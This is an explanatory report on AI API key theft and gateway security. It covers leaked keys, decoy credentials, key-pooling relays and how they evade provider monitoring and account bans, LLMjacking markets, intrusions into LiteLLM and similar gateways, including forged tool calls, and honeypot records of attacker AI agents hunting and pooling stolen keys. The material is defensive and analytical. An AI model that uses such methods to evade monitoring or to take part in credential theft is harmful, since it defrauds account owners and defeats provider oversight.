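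Scanners are most likely to miss secrets in places where their makers don't expect them. The researchers who scanned the packages told TechTalks that existing tools often missed the Claude Code leaks because the credentials were inside approved commands in a settings file. Radware found that many scanners didn't yet check agents' instruction files either. Scans of public code also can't find keys pasted into a conversation or left in a private log. Sonar and others now sell scanners that cover some of these cases by checking prompts and files before they leave the developer's computer.

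Leaked keys can keep working for years after they are found. In January 2026 GitGuardian retested credentials that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. The owner has to revoke a leaked key, because deleting it from the code leaves it in any copies other people have made. After developers removed hardcoded credentials from 107 skill repositories, Chen and colleagues still found them in more than 50 copies of the projects.

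### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential has no legitimate use, so any attempt to use it reveals a theft. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, a security researcher known as hrbrmstr describes planting decoys for Amazon's cloud service on fake workstations in August and September 2026. On 29 August a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets and within ten seconds was trying to run the cheapest of Amazon's own text models. All 19 attempts failed because the decoys had no permissions. A machine in Brussels did much the same on 3 September, also within ten seconds. The thief's software had been looking for the settings files of Claude, Cursor and other AI tools as well as ordinary cloud credentials.

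The test shows that some thieves automatically try stolen cloud credentials on AI models, and can do so much faster than a company could replace a key. It can't show how common this is or whether one person was behind all the machines. Because every request failed, it also can't show what the thief would have done with a working credential. Another group that used the decoys instead checked how many emails and text messages the account could send.

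A script that tries every key it finds may be unable to tell a decoy from a real key, as hrbrmstr says of thieves in general, but *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites work in which attacking AI agents could skip machines they suspected of being traps. *PHANTOM* (2026) criticises existing decoys for being static and aims to make them fit the organisation they supposedly belong to. It is also hard to say how much protection decoys add, because few studies compare a system that has decoys with an equally secure one that doesn't (*Optional Traps*, 2026).

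Decoy credentials can also go in the model's context, where they may reveal that someone is persuading the agent to give up secrets. In *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026), the tools use the real credentials while the model sees only fakes, so a fake in the agent's reply is a warning. The method doesn't cover credentials in tool-call arguments, so it would miss a password in a database command. Many of the secrets in Claude Code's settings files got there through commands like that.

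## How does middleware pool API keys, and why does access persist when accounts are closed?

Pooling middleware holds many API keys or accounts and uses them to serve requests sent to a single address. Companies use it to keep their programs running when one account reaches its usage limit. Resellers and criminals use it too, and they also benefit because a model provider can close one of their accounts without cutting off anyone who was using it.

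### One request through a pool

Suppose the software company's gateway holds five API keys, each from a separate account with the same model provider. The support agent has just read a complaint and needs the model to choose its next step.

1. The agent's software sends the request to the gateway's address, along with its virtual key.
2. The gateway looks up the virtual key in its own list. It checks that the key is still valid, that it covers the requested model and that the agent has money left in its budget.
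3. The gateway chooses one of the five accounts. It might take them in turn, pick the least busy one or keep a whole conversation on the same account.
4. The gateway replaces the virtual key with the chosen account's provider key and forwards the request.
5. The provider checks the provider key, runs the model, charges the account and returns the reply.
6. The gateway records how much text the model read and wrote, deducts the cost from the support agent's budget and passes the reply back.
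7. If the provider refuses the request, perhaps because the account has reached its limit or no longer exists, the gateway marks that account as unavailable and tries another.

The agent's software gets the reply after at most a short delay, with no indication of which account paid for it or that a different account failed first. The company can also replace a provider key without changing the agent.

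Pooling works best with keys from separate accounts. Ten keys from one account all stop working when the provider closes that account, and they add no capacity if the provider sets its limits per account. Five accounts with a limit of 100 requests a minute each allow 500 in total.

Pooling also splits up the information needed to trace a request. The provider knows the account and the gateway's network address, while the caller knows only the gateway's address and a virtual key. Only the middleware has a record that connects the two, so a provider that wants to know who sent a harmful request has to ask whoever runs the middleware. A company will usually have logs and a reason to help, but a reseller may have neither.

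A provider that monitors each account separately also sees less of what any one person does. If someone sends 100 requests to a pool that rotates through five accounts, each account carries about 20 of them, mixed with other people's requests.

### Gateways, integration platforms and relays

Gateways, integration platforms and relays all hold credentials and use them on a caller's behalf. They differ in who runs them and whose credentials they hold.

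| | Gateway | Integration platform | Relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | The organisation whose agents use it | A vendor, for its customers | A third party, for its users or subscribers |
| What it holds | The organisation's own provider keys | Customers' tokens for mail, code and other business services | Model accounts or keys that the operator bought, registered, borrowed or stole |
| Ordinary uses | Budgets, backup accounts, one place to revoke access | Connecting an agent to many services without building each connection | One bill and one interface for several providers; sharing the cost of an account |
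| Effect of closing one upstream account | Usually small | That customer loses that service | Usually small |

The last row differs because model access is interchangeable, unlike most other access. The support agent's request can go through any working account with the same provider. But if the mail service revokes the support mailbox's token, no other customer's token will open that mailbox, so an integration platform doesn't make anyone's access harder to cut off.

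The same program can serve as a gateway or a relay. A company might install an open-source gateway to manage keys it pays for, and a reseller might use the same software to manage stolen ones. Some relays fall between these cases, such as one that lets a group of friends share a subscription, which involves no theft but may break the provider's terms.

### The arithmetic of persistence

Suppose a relay has five accounts, and the provider closes each one with probability 0.2 in any given week. If the closures are independent, meaning that the loss of one account doesn't make the loss of another more likely, the probability of losing all five in the same week is

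0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.2⁵ = 0.00032,

or about 1 in 3,000. The relay loses one account a week on average, but its users will almost never find that none of them work.

Now suppose there is also a 0.05 chance each week that the provider works out that the accounts belong together and closes them all. The relay loses everything if that happens, or if it doesn't happen and all five accounts fail separately:

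0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00032 ≈ 0.0503.

This is about 157 times the earlier figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance of a linked closure. The difference grows over time. If the operator replaces lost accounts at the end of each week, these are the chances of losing the whole pool:

| | In one week | At least once in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Independent closures only | 0.03% | 1.7% |
| With a 5% weekly chance of a linked closure | 5.03% | 93% |

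A larger pool doesn't protect the operator much against linked closures. With ten accounts, the chance that all of them fail independently in the same week drops to about one in ten million, but the chance of a linked closure is still 5%. For the provider, closing more accounts one at a time works much less well than finding the links between them. To reach a 5% weekly chance of shutting down the five-account relay that way, it would have to close each account with probability 0.55 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). A rule strict enough to close more than half of a relay's accounts every week would probably also close many honest customers' accounts.

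By the same calculation, if closed accounts aren't replaced and each closure is independent of the others, the chance that all five accounts are gone after ten weeks is about 57%. The operator therefore needs a steady supply of new accounts or keys to keep a relay running for months.

These probabilities are invented, and real closures are rarely independent or simultaneous. A provider might find three of the five accounts because the operator paid for them with the same card, and miss the other two. Even an operator that loses every account still has the software and the customers, so it can add new accounts behind the same address and resume the service.

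### What Google found in May 2026

Government-linked hackers have started using both pooling software and tools that supply it with new accounts, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). The group labels a cluster of related hacking activity "UNC", for uncategorised, until it can say more about who is responsible. Two clusters in its May report, UNC5673 and UNC6201, have links to China.

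UNC5673 has mainly targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia. Google found the cluster using Claude-Relay-Service, a publicly available program that lets users pool several Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts and share the cost. The cluster also used CLI-Proxy-API, a proxy server that supports similar pooling and lets software written for one company's models work with another's.

Google observed the cluster UNC6201 attempting to use a public script that registers premium accounts with model providers and immediately cancels them, presumably so that a trial never becomes a paid subscription. The script allegedly handles the whole process, including the checks meant to confirm that a person is signing up. Google doesn't report how many accounts UNC6201 obtained or whether the script worked.

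Google sorts the tools it observed into five types. The last column describes possible misuse, and much of Google's wording there is conditional.

| Type of tool | What it does | How an attacker could use it |
|---|---|---|
| API gateways and aggregators | Put many API keys behind one address | Resell unauthorised access and hide individual users' traffic from safety monitoring |
| Account provisioning | Create and verify accounts automatically | Exploit free credit and keep a supply of disposable accounts |
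| Client interfaces | Provide a desktop or terminal program for using models | Manage a complicated set of proxies and accounts with less technical skill |
| Infrastructure management | Show logs and remaining quota for many proxies in one place | Coordinate hundreds of compromised or rotated accounts |
| Anti-detection and masking | Separate the technical traces that identify a browser or computer | Avoid automated detection and bans |

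A company with its own gateway could have ordinary uses for the aggregators, client programs and management tools. It is much harder to think of an honest reason for a model provider's customer to register accounts in bulk through a disguised browser. Finding several of these tools together is therefore better evidence of abuse than finding an aggregator alone.

In an appendix, Google describes attackers downloading projects such as CLIProxyAPI and configuring them as "a persistent aggregation layer for managing API keys". The layer is persistent because the attacker's other software keeps using one address while the keys behind it change. An attacker can therefore build an automated hacking tool on it without having to rewrite the tool whenever a provider closes an account.

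Google observed UNC5673 using pooling software and UNC6201 trying to use a registration script. It inferred the purpose from what the tools do, which is reasonable, since a group that spies on governments has an interest in hiding its requests and keeping access after bans. The evidence is weaker for Google's broader claim that attackers have moved to "industrial-scale consumption" of AI models. The report doesn't give the number of accounts in any pool, the number of requests that passed through it, or how long it lasted.

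### LLMjacking and the resale market

A relay can also run on stolen keys. The security company Sysdig identified the first LLMjacking campaign in May 2024. Security Boulevard's *Novel LLMjacking Attacks Target Cloud-Based AI Models* (2024) reported that the attackers apparently planned to sell their access to other hackers. According to Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024), by September attackers had also begun using stolen cloud credentials to switch on models that the victim had not enabled. Sysdig put the potential cost to a victim at more than $100,000 a day.

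Some resellers don't need to steal a key. Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* describes a campaign in which attackers looked for AI systems, including MCP servers, that their owners had left exposed or poorly protected, checked that they worked and sold access to them. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that honeypots, decoy systems that record attacks, logged 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day. Attacks on decoys show how intensively someone is searching, but not how many real systems the attackers reached or how much access they sold.

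The most detailed recent evidence comes from Mandiant, Google's incident response business, which investigated several LLMjacking cases in 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group published the findings on 2 November in *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which puts the fraudulent bills in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports that Google observed charges of more than $100,000 in one day, and totals that reached $1 million at some organisations before they revoked the access. The victims were in finance, retail, technology and transport, in North America, South America and Asia-Pacific.

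The attackers most often got in with stolen or exposed cloud credentials. These can be more useful than a model key because some let a thief create more keys and turn on new services. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that several victims had never activated the AI service they were billed for. A company can therefore suffer LLMjacking without using AI models itself.

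A cluster of attackers that Google calls UNC6993 got into one victim's cloud through a misconfigured key for a service account, which is a non-human identity. They tried to create more keys and enable AI services, and quickly ran up more than $100,000 in charges, according to Google's account in TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*. The attackers also ran a web page that posed as a portal for joining a group of AI users. They used it to persuade people to copy an access token from the real AI service and paste it in, which gave the attackers access without a password or a second factor.

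Another attacker kept creating and deleting service accounts inside a victim's cloud to get around rate limits, and watched the victim's billing page to see what the activity cost. This is a form of pooling in which every account belongs to the same victim. It spreads the load but gives little protection against closure, because the victim can stop all the activity by shutting the attacker out of the cloud project.

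#### LLM mixers and Jet Night

Google found that some criminals now specialise in stealing access and others in selling it through relays, which Google calls "LLM mixers". A mixer pools stolen credentials, measures each subscriber's usage and hides where requests come from. It does much the same job as the software company's gateway, except that the credentials are stolen.

One mixer, Jet Night, advertised unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month. *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking* (Duggan, 2026), a summary by a small security company, reports that a comparable legitimate plan costs between $100 and $250. Jet Night made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours and passed nearly $1 million in costs to a victim. It would have to sell about 16,000 monthly subscriptions to cover that bill.

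That comparison supports Google's view that Jet Night relies on stolen keys to profit, but a low price alone doesn't prove it. A relay can also undercut the provider by sharing flat-rate subscriptions among people who each use only part of one, or by using up free trials. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026) found illicit sellers offering discounts of 70% to 90%. David (2026), in *LLMjacking*, advises ordinary buyers to treat any such offer as a warning sign, and mentions Reddit posts advertising unlimited premium AI for around $20 a month. Buyers usually can't check where the access comes from.

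Jet Night also posted outage notices on Telegram. Duggan doesn't say what caused the outages, which may have been ordinary technical faults. The notices show that pooling doesn't guarantee continuous service and that a mixer can keep customers informed while it restores access.

#### How large is the market?

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls these relays "transfer stations" and reports that they can generate tens of millions of calls a day, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In some of its cases, attackers added an exposed credential to a relay within minutes. Unit 42 also warns that recent attacks on npm, the main public library of JavaScript software, captured enough credentials to supply relays for years, though this forecast depends on how many owners replace their keys.

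Truesec, another security company, cites research that found almost 33,000 internet addresses with software for distributing and reselling AI quota, and describes them as one operation. If the figure is right, the network is large, but we can infer little from it about how much stolen access was on sale, because an address isn't an account or a customer.

The losses are hard to add up because Google, Unit 42 and Okta each describe a victim with a bill of nearly $1 million, and some or all of these may be the same case. As Duggan points out, Google doesn't give the number of victims or their total losses, and the cases it chose to publish are large ones. All three companies sell security products or services. Their reports are good evidence that very large thefts happen, but not of what a typical victim loses.

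A smaller bill can do more harm when the victim is also smaller. Okta describes a software architect who received an unexpected charge of $25,000. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* describes a company whose bill for 48 hours of unauthorised use threatened to bankrupt it. A Google representative initially indicated that the company would probably have to pay, citing customers' shared responsibility for the security of their accounts.

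The harm also extends beyond the account holder. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes a politically motivated hacker who used stolen API keys in a campaign against several victims. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told reporters that securing AI accounts would also protect other people from "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks".

### Buyers in places that providers don't serve

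Besides offering low prices, relays serve customers who can't buy access directly because the provider has banned them or doesn't operate in their country. Sysdig reported in 2024 that some LLMjackers sold access to banned users and to organisations in sanctioned countries.

China is probably the clearest example. Anthropic blocks users and companies there, but people can still reach its models through VPNs, which route internet traffic through another country, or through third-party proxies, according to ChinaTechNews' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026). Chow (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code 'backdoor' risks* that Claude Code is popular with Chinese developers even though Anthropic has never offered it in China. Many of them presumably want help writing software, as developers elsewhere do.

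Some relays cater to this market. Duggan mentions one that reinstalls the genuine command-line programs for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex and changes their settings files. It was aimed at users in mainland China and at some subsidiaries. The security company Symantec described the relay in a report, which The Hacker News summarised. Duggan had not read the Symantec report, so this account is third-hand.

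This demand makes relays harder to eliminate. If a provider shuts one down, the relay's law-abiding customers still can't buy the service officially, so they have a reason to look for another relay. The lack of official access also gives honest developers a reason to send their prompts and code through a stranger's server, which can read them and might alter the replies.

### What detection costs honest users

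To close a whole pool, a provider has to find something that the accounts in it have in common. Google recommends analysing data about the network infrastructure that API aggregators use. A provider could also look for shared payment details or for accounts whose activity rises and falls together. But honest accounts can have all of these things in common too. Employees of one company may share a network address, and several departments may pay with the same card.

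Even an accurate test can flag many honest accounts if pools are rare. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to pools. Its test catches 90% of the pooled accounts and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. It will then flag 900 pooled accounts and 999 honest ones, so more than half of the flagged customers have done nothing wrong. Any provider with many more honest customers than dishonest ones faces this problem. The provider could have a person review each flagged account before closing it, but the relay would keep working during the review.

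A mistaken linked closure also harms an honest customer more than the loss of one account would. The software company has five accounts so that its support agent can keep working if one fails. If the provider mistakes the company for a reseller, it may close all five at once, leaving the gateway with no account to switch to.

Detection can also reduce users' privacy. In July 2026 a cybersecurity platform affiliated with China's industry ministry warned that some versions of Claude Code contained a "security backdoor". It said the program could send users' locations and identifying information to Anthropic without their consent, and told users to uninstall it or upgrade to a version without the code. The Chinese technology company Alibaba told employees it would ban Claude Code. Anthropic replied that it had never authorised anyone in China to use the program, and said the mechanism was necessary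 for security (Hale, 2026, *China warns users of alleged 'security backdoor vulnerabilities' in Anthropic's Claude Code*).

The Chinese government and Anthropic both have interests in this dispute, and the word "backdoor" suggests more than the reported ability to send identifying data. But the same conflict would exist between any provider and its users. A provider can enforce a regional ban more reliably if its software reports where the user is. The software may then collect the same information from permitted customers, who may reasonably want to know about that first.

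When a thief has taken over an account, closing it also cuts off its owner. In *Urgent Request for Remediation and Compensation Plan*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer says Google notified them that it had suspended their project because its activity looked like hijacking. The notice suggested that the customer's organisation might have published a key by accident. The customer was also left with $1,900 in charges, which they disputed. This is one customer's report, but some loss of service is hard to avoid because the thief's requests and the owner's may carry the same key. A provider can reduce the damage by revoking only the stolen key, if the thief hasn't used it to create others.

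Spending limits avoid some of these problems because the provider doesn't have to decide who is honest. According to Duggan, Google recommends budget alerts and detailed quotas for AI services. An alert only helps if somebody reads it in time, whereas a hard limit stops the spending automatically. With a limit of $1,000 a day, the company that lost $82,314 in 48 hours would have lost about $2,000. But the same limit would also stop the company's own software on an unusually busy day. Customers with large and irregular workloads, such as METR, would need a much higher one.

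## How are gateways broken into, and how can the damage be contained?

A spending limit caps the loss from one stolen key. But a gateway holds many keys, so someone who breaks into it can take them all at once and may be able to issue new ones. Attackers have broken in through flaws in gateways exposed to the internet, and by tampering with the software that companies install to run a gateway.

### What an intruder can reach from one gateway

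Most of the public evidence concerns LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway. Microsoft, which sells security software, has investigated an attack on a LiteLLM gateway. It lists the secrets and settings that the gateway may hold or fetch while running.

| What the gateway has | What an intruder could do with it |
|---|---|
| Provider keys | Run models from anywhere at the company's expense |
| Master key, the administrator's credential for the gateway | Create virtual keys and change their limits |
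| Virtual keys | Send requests through the gateway as any of the company's agents |
| Database address and password | Copy the stored model settings and keys |
| Routing settings | See, and perhaps change, where each request goes |

The gateway is usually a single running program, and every part of it can access everything in the table. An intruder who can run a command inside that program gets the same access, even if the flaw that let them in was in a minor feature.

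A gateway may also have access to much more than the model providers. *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, by the cloud security company Wiz, notes that a LiteLLM gateway can have permissions in the cloud account of the company using it and connections to internal services through MCP servers. LiteLLM's documentation page *supported endpoints* describes one MCP address for all of a company's tool servers, so a break-in at the gateway could expose the support agent's tools too.

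An intruder can also forge tool calls, because model replies pass through the gateway as readable text. Suppose a reply contains a call to look up a customer. The intruder can replace it with a call to email the customer's record to an outside address. The agent's software can't detect the change, so it sends the email using the agent's own mailbox token, which the intruder never has to steal. Microsoft reported no forged calls in the attacks it investigated, where the intruders wanted keys and computing power.

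### How an attacker took over a LiteLLM gateway

In August 2026, Microsoft described attacks on three AI systems, including a six-stage attack on a LiteLLM gateway that was open to the internet.

1. **Entry.** The attacker got the gateway to run commands. Microsoft thinks they probably used LiteLLM's feature for testing a connection to an MCP server, which starts whatever program its user names. A flaw in another component may have let them use the feature without logging in.
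2. **Secrets.** The attacker's code read the gateway's environment variables, picked out anything that looked like a key or password, and sent it to the attacker's server. It had three ways of sending the data, in case the company had blocked one.
3. **More software.** The gateway downloaded another program, which the attacker had disguised as an ordinary system service.
4. **Mining.** The attacker searched the machine for other criminals' cryptocurrency miners, removed their scheduled tasks and prepared to run a miner of their own.
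5. **Database.** Using the database password from stage 2, the attacker logged in to the gateway's database and copied its records of models and virtual keys. These records can include provider keys.
6. **Lasting access.** The attacker added a login key to one of the machine's accounts, installed hidden programs that restarted themselves, and protected some files against deletion.

The attacker seems to have needed software flaws only at stage 1. The database, for example, accepted the login because the password was genuine. Installing LiteLLM's update afterwards would stop others from getting in the same way, but wouldn't remove the attacker's login key or cancel the copied provider keys.

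Microsoft has high confidence that the attacker came in through the exposed gateway. It is less definite about the flaws, which it calls "consistent with" what it saw.

SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026) describes another case of cryptomining, on a LiteLLM server that had access to Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. The server was mining on 12 June 2026, according to the security company Darktrace's account in KBI.Media's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface*. Some intruders probably run the same mining software on every machine they enter, without checking whether it holds valuable keys. The attacker in Microsoft's case did check, since their code queried LiteLLM's database tables by name.

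### RAGFlow and Kestra

The program RAGFlow finds relevant passages in a company's documents and gives them to a model. It stores provider keys, as a gateway does, though it isn't one. In Microsoft's RAGFlow case, the attacker first made the server fetch a web address of their choosing (server-side request forgery), which can reveal that a server is vulnerable. Several days later, the attacker was running code on the server.

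The attacker then changed RAGFlow's startup files so that hidden code would load whenever the program started. Each time someone entered a provider key in the settings, this code sent a copy to the attacker. It also suppressed its own error messages, so RAGFlow would seem to work normally even if the copying failed. Microsoft found no cryptocurrency miner in this attack.

A company trying to recover from a suspected leak might replace its provider keys and enter the new ones into the same server, and the attacker would then receive those too.

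Kestra runs automated workflows, so it normally executes commands. The attacker probably got past its login page through a known flaw, then created a workflow that ran their commands. Kestra could also control Docker, the software that runs containers on the machine, which let the attacker read the environment variables of other containers. A password could therefore leak from a program that had no flaw and no connection to AI. The attacker also installed a cryptocurrency miner and later saved collected data in Kestra's storage.

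### The flaws and what each one allowed

Wiz's decoy servers also recorded attacks through the connection-testing feature and through a separate flaw in how LiteLLM checks tokens for MCP. When a token failed the check, LiteLLM created a user record with no restrictions instead of refusing the request, so any token worked, even a single letter. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes attempts to exploit another LiteLLM flaw, beginning within days of the flaw's disclosure on 10 April 2026.

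| Flaw | Where it was | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42271 | LiteLLM's test of MCP connections | A logged-in user could run commands on the server |
| CVE-2026-48710 | Starlette, a web framework that LiteLLM uses | In some set-ups, an outsider could reach that test without logging in |
| CVE-2026-59822 | LiteLLM's MCP gateway | Anyone could use the MCP gateway with a made-up token |
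| CVE-2026-40217 | LiteLLM's feature for custom safety checks | An attacker could run code on the server |
| CVE-2026-49869 | Kestra's login | An outsider could create and run a workflow |

Microsoft couldn't establish which flaw the RAGFlow attacker used. Several published flaws could explain the attack, including two that let a logged-in user run code by putting it in a text template.

The flaws that let attackers into gateways are mostly old kinds of mistake, such as a login check that someone can bypass or a form that runs whatever a user types. They don't involve prompt injection, so an attacker could still break into a company's gateway even if its model resisted every injected instruction.

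### The poisoned LiteLLM releases of March 2026

A gateway that no outsider can reach may still install harmful software. LiteLLM's developers distribute it through PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. On 24 March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP published two malicious versions there, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8.

The group had already compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran in their automated build process. According to *TeamPCP Backdoors LiteLLM Versions* (2026), this is probably how the group got into LiteLLM. A build process often holds the credential for publishing new versions, which a compromised scanner may be able to steal.

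The malicious code collected login keys, cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. It could also spread through Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines, and install a backdoor. According to Trend Micro, a security company, the code encrypted the stolen data before sending it out, which would make the theft harder to spot in network traffic.

PyPI had removed both versions by the next day, but even a short period can be enough for them to spread, because many companies' build systems automatically download the latest version of a package. Removing a package from PyPI doesn't remove it from machines that have already installed it. Developers also use LiteLLM as a component of other programs, so some victims may never have run a gateway.

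An estimate soon after the attack put the damage at "tens of thousands of environments". An environment can be a laptop, a build server or a container that exists for two minutes, so one company can account for many of them. Suppose one company's build system installed the package in 200 temporary containers, each with the same 30 credentials. The stolen data would contain 200 × 30 = 6,000 entries, but only 30 distinct credentials from one company.

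The number of affected organisations can also be larger than the number of stolen identities. A contractor's login may open several clients' systems, and a supplier's may open hundreds. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes a separate attack in which a compromise affecting one backup service gave attackers access to more than 2,250 customer accounts. Investigators can count stolen credentials quickly if they have the data, but finding out who owns each one and what it opened takes much longer.

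### What decoy servers recorded

Several companies run honeypots that imitate AI servers. SecurityWeek's *LLMs in Attacker Crosshairs, Warns Threat Intel Firm* reports that the security company GreyNoise recorded more than 91,000 attack sessions on its honeypots between October 2025 and January 2026. Enterprise Security Tech's *Attackers Are Quietly Mapping the AI Stack* reports that these honeypots imitated Ollama, a program for running models on the user's own machines.

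GreyNoise identified two campaigns. In one, which peaked over Christmas, attackers tried to make servers send requests to outside addresses. In the other, they compiled a list of AI servers, looking for badly configured gateways that would give them free use of paid models.

The attackers usually began with a harmless question. *How many states are there in the United States?* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the same question, quoted in its title, appeared repeatedly in the logs of another honeypot. Any server that answers it has a working model that strangers can use. Stevens thinks the people asking may want to use the models rather than break into the servers.

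Much of this traffic is only searching. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes another set of 14 decoys, which imitated LiteLLM and two programs for running models. In four weeks they received 426,832 requests from 11,312 internet addresses, or about 1,100 requests per decoy per day. Roughly three quarters of the requests were only for information such as the list of models or the software version. Requests for a model to write something came from only about 6% of the addresses, fewer than 700.

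Wiz ran decoys of LiteLLM and many other AI programs for 90 days. It published no totals, but it described the attackers' methods in detail. Some attackers read LiteLLM's master key from the running program's memory, because the key wasn't in any file. On decoys that still had LiteLLM's default master key, attackers asked the model to identify itself, which would help them decide whether the access was worth stealing. One attacker hid a cryptocurrency miner in a folder named like Claude Code's settings folder, where an administrator might overlook it.

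Attackers can also use a gateway without stealing anything from it. Zenity Labs' *bring your own agent hijacking exposed ai backends to power offensive operations* reports that in March 2026 someone connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to a decoy LiteLLM gateway. Zenity had deliberately left a default key in place, which let the stranger's agent send its requests to the gateway.

#### Amazon's record of AI agents hunting for keys

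*Amazon Threat Intelligence observes threat actors running cybercrime campaigns with ARTEX AI agents* (2026), by Amazon's security chief CJ Moses, describes what the company's MadPot decoys captured between 3 October and 5 November. ARTEX is an open-source program in which AI agents look for ways into computer systems. Its developer said it was for authorised security testing, but criminals use it too.

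The decoys posed as services for running AI models, and attackers' agents began using them as their own models. Because each request to a model contains the whole conversation so far, Amazon received the agents' notes on campaigns against other people's systems.

*AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026), Digital Matters' summary of the notes, describes a campaign in which agents looked for LiteLLM, One API and similar gateways, and for programs such as Dify and Open WebUI that keep provider keys in their settings. The agents took any keys they found, tested them and added the working ones to a pool. The pool then supplied the models that ran the agents, so the search for more keys was billed to the accounts whose keys had been stolen.

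The agents graded their finds from 1 to 3. A lead was level 1, and a key that worked in a request was level 2. Level 3 was something of clear value, such as readable data or an account with money in it. The agents gave low priority to keys that had been public for more than 30 days, perhaps because other thieves would have used them up.

Most of the methods were simple. The agents looked for default passwords, management pages with no login, and unfinished installations where the first visitor could become the administrator. They also tried to exploit known flaws in some of the programs.

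The "hundreds of targets" in the notes are systems the agents investigated, and the agents may have failed to break into many of them. The agents also assigned the grades themselves, and nobody has published a check of those grades against the owners' records. The FBI reports real victims of ARTEX, including about 67,000 people whose personal information attackers took from South Korean financial institutions, but it doesn't say that those attackers got in through AI gateways.

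A later Amazon study shows how fast such an agent can work. Faisal (2026), in *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes*, describes a decoy MCP server with a tool that appeared to hand out cloud credentials. An attacker's agent picked that tool 348 milliseconds after reading the server's tool list. It tested the fake credentials within ten seconds and carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes.

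*Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (Boero, 2026) reports that the same research found a rise of about 800% in attempts against AI systems over six months. This is good evidence of growing interest, but not of successful break-ins, since one automated scanner can produce thousands of attempts. To estimate the number of break-ins, researchers would need to know how many real gateways have the same weaknesses and what happened when attackers tried to exploit them.

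### Limiting what an intruder can get

#### Keep the gateway off the public internet

The support agent runs on the company's own network, so its gateway doesn't need to accept connections from outside. Microsoft recommends requiring a login for every part of a gateway and keeping its management pages off the internet. Doing both would stop most of the methods in the ARTEX agents' notes.

Private access also gives a company time to install updates. Attackers tried the LiteLLM flaw that Zenity described within days of its disclosure, and Wiz finds that they often start work on an attack as soon as a fix appears in public code, before the flaw has an official number. Sometimes there is no update to install. When Digital Matters published its summary, nobody had named a fixed version for a login flaw in One API.

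A private network wouldn't have stopped the two poisoned LiteLLM releases, because the company itself installs the software inside the network. Waiting a few days before installing new versions would have avoided both releases, but it would also delay urgent security fixes. An attacker who already controls another machine on the network can also reach a private gateway.

#### Store secrets somewhere else

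Microsoft advises keeping provider keys in a secret store rather than in environment variables. A secret store is a separate service that gives out keys only to approved programs. An intruder who copied the gateway's environment variables would then get fewer keys. The store can also record each request for a key, which would help investigators work out what the intruder took.

This gives the keys only limited protection, because the gateway still has to obtain a provider key before using it. An intruder who can run code on the gateway may be able to request the key the same way or read it from memory, as Wiz's attackers did with the master key. Keeping the key out of the gateway requires a credential broker, which makes or signs the request on the gateway's behalf.

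#### Set limits in two places

LiteLLM can give each virtual key a budget and limit how often it sends requests, according to Intel's *Accessing Models*, a guide to one such set-up. If the support agent's virtual key has a limit of $20 a day, a thief who steals only that key can spend no more than that each day.

But the gateway enforces this limit, and a thief with the provider key can bypass the gateway. Someone with the master key could raise the limit. The company therefore needs another limit at the provider, where the intruder can't change it. If it has 30 agents limited to $20 a day each, they can spend at most $600 a day in total. A provider limit of $700 a day would leave a little room and still cap the loss from a stolen provider key. METR had no way to set such a limit on the key it lost.

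#### Restrict outgoing traffic

A gateway needs to contact its model providers, its database and perhaps some tool servers. Microsoft recommends blocking all other outbound connections. In the LiteLLM attack, this could have stopped the gateway from downloading the miner and sending its secrets to the attacker's server.

The block on outgoing connections has to cover DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, as well as ordinary web traffic. Attackers in that case also used DNS, which can carry small amounts of data inside the names being looked up. The block wouldn't have stopped the Kestra attacker from saving stolen data in Kestra itself, where they might have been able to collect it later by visiting the exposed server.

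A company can also watch for behaviour that is unusual for a gateway. LiteLLM passes messages between programs and rarely needs to open a command line. Microsoft and Wiz recommend an alert when it does, which would work even if the attacker used an unknown flaw.

### Which keys should a company revoke first?

A company that discovers an intruder on its gateway may have little time. The thieves in hrbrmstr's experiment tried stolen cloud credentials within ten seconds, and the FBI reports that in some ARTEX intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The following order is based on what each credential can do and whether it still works after the gateway is shut off.

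1. **Disconnect the gateway from the network, but keep the machine for investigators.** This stops further theft and forged tool calls. It also makes the master key and the virtual keys useless for the moment, since only the gateway accepts them.
2. **Revoke any credential that can create others.** The gateway's cloud permissions are the most likely example. The company should also delete any accounts or keys that the intruder has already created, or they will keep working.
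3. **Revoke tool tokens and provider keys.** Tokens that open private data come first, because nobody can take back a copied customer record. Provider keys with no spending limit come next.
4. **Change the database password.** This is more urgent if outsiders can connect to the database directly, and then it belongs with step 2.
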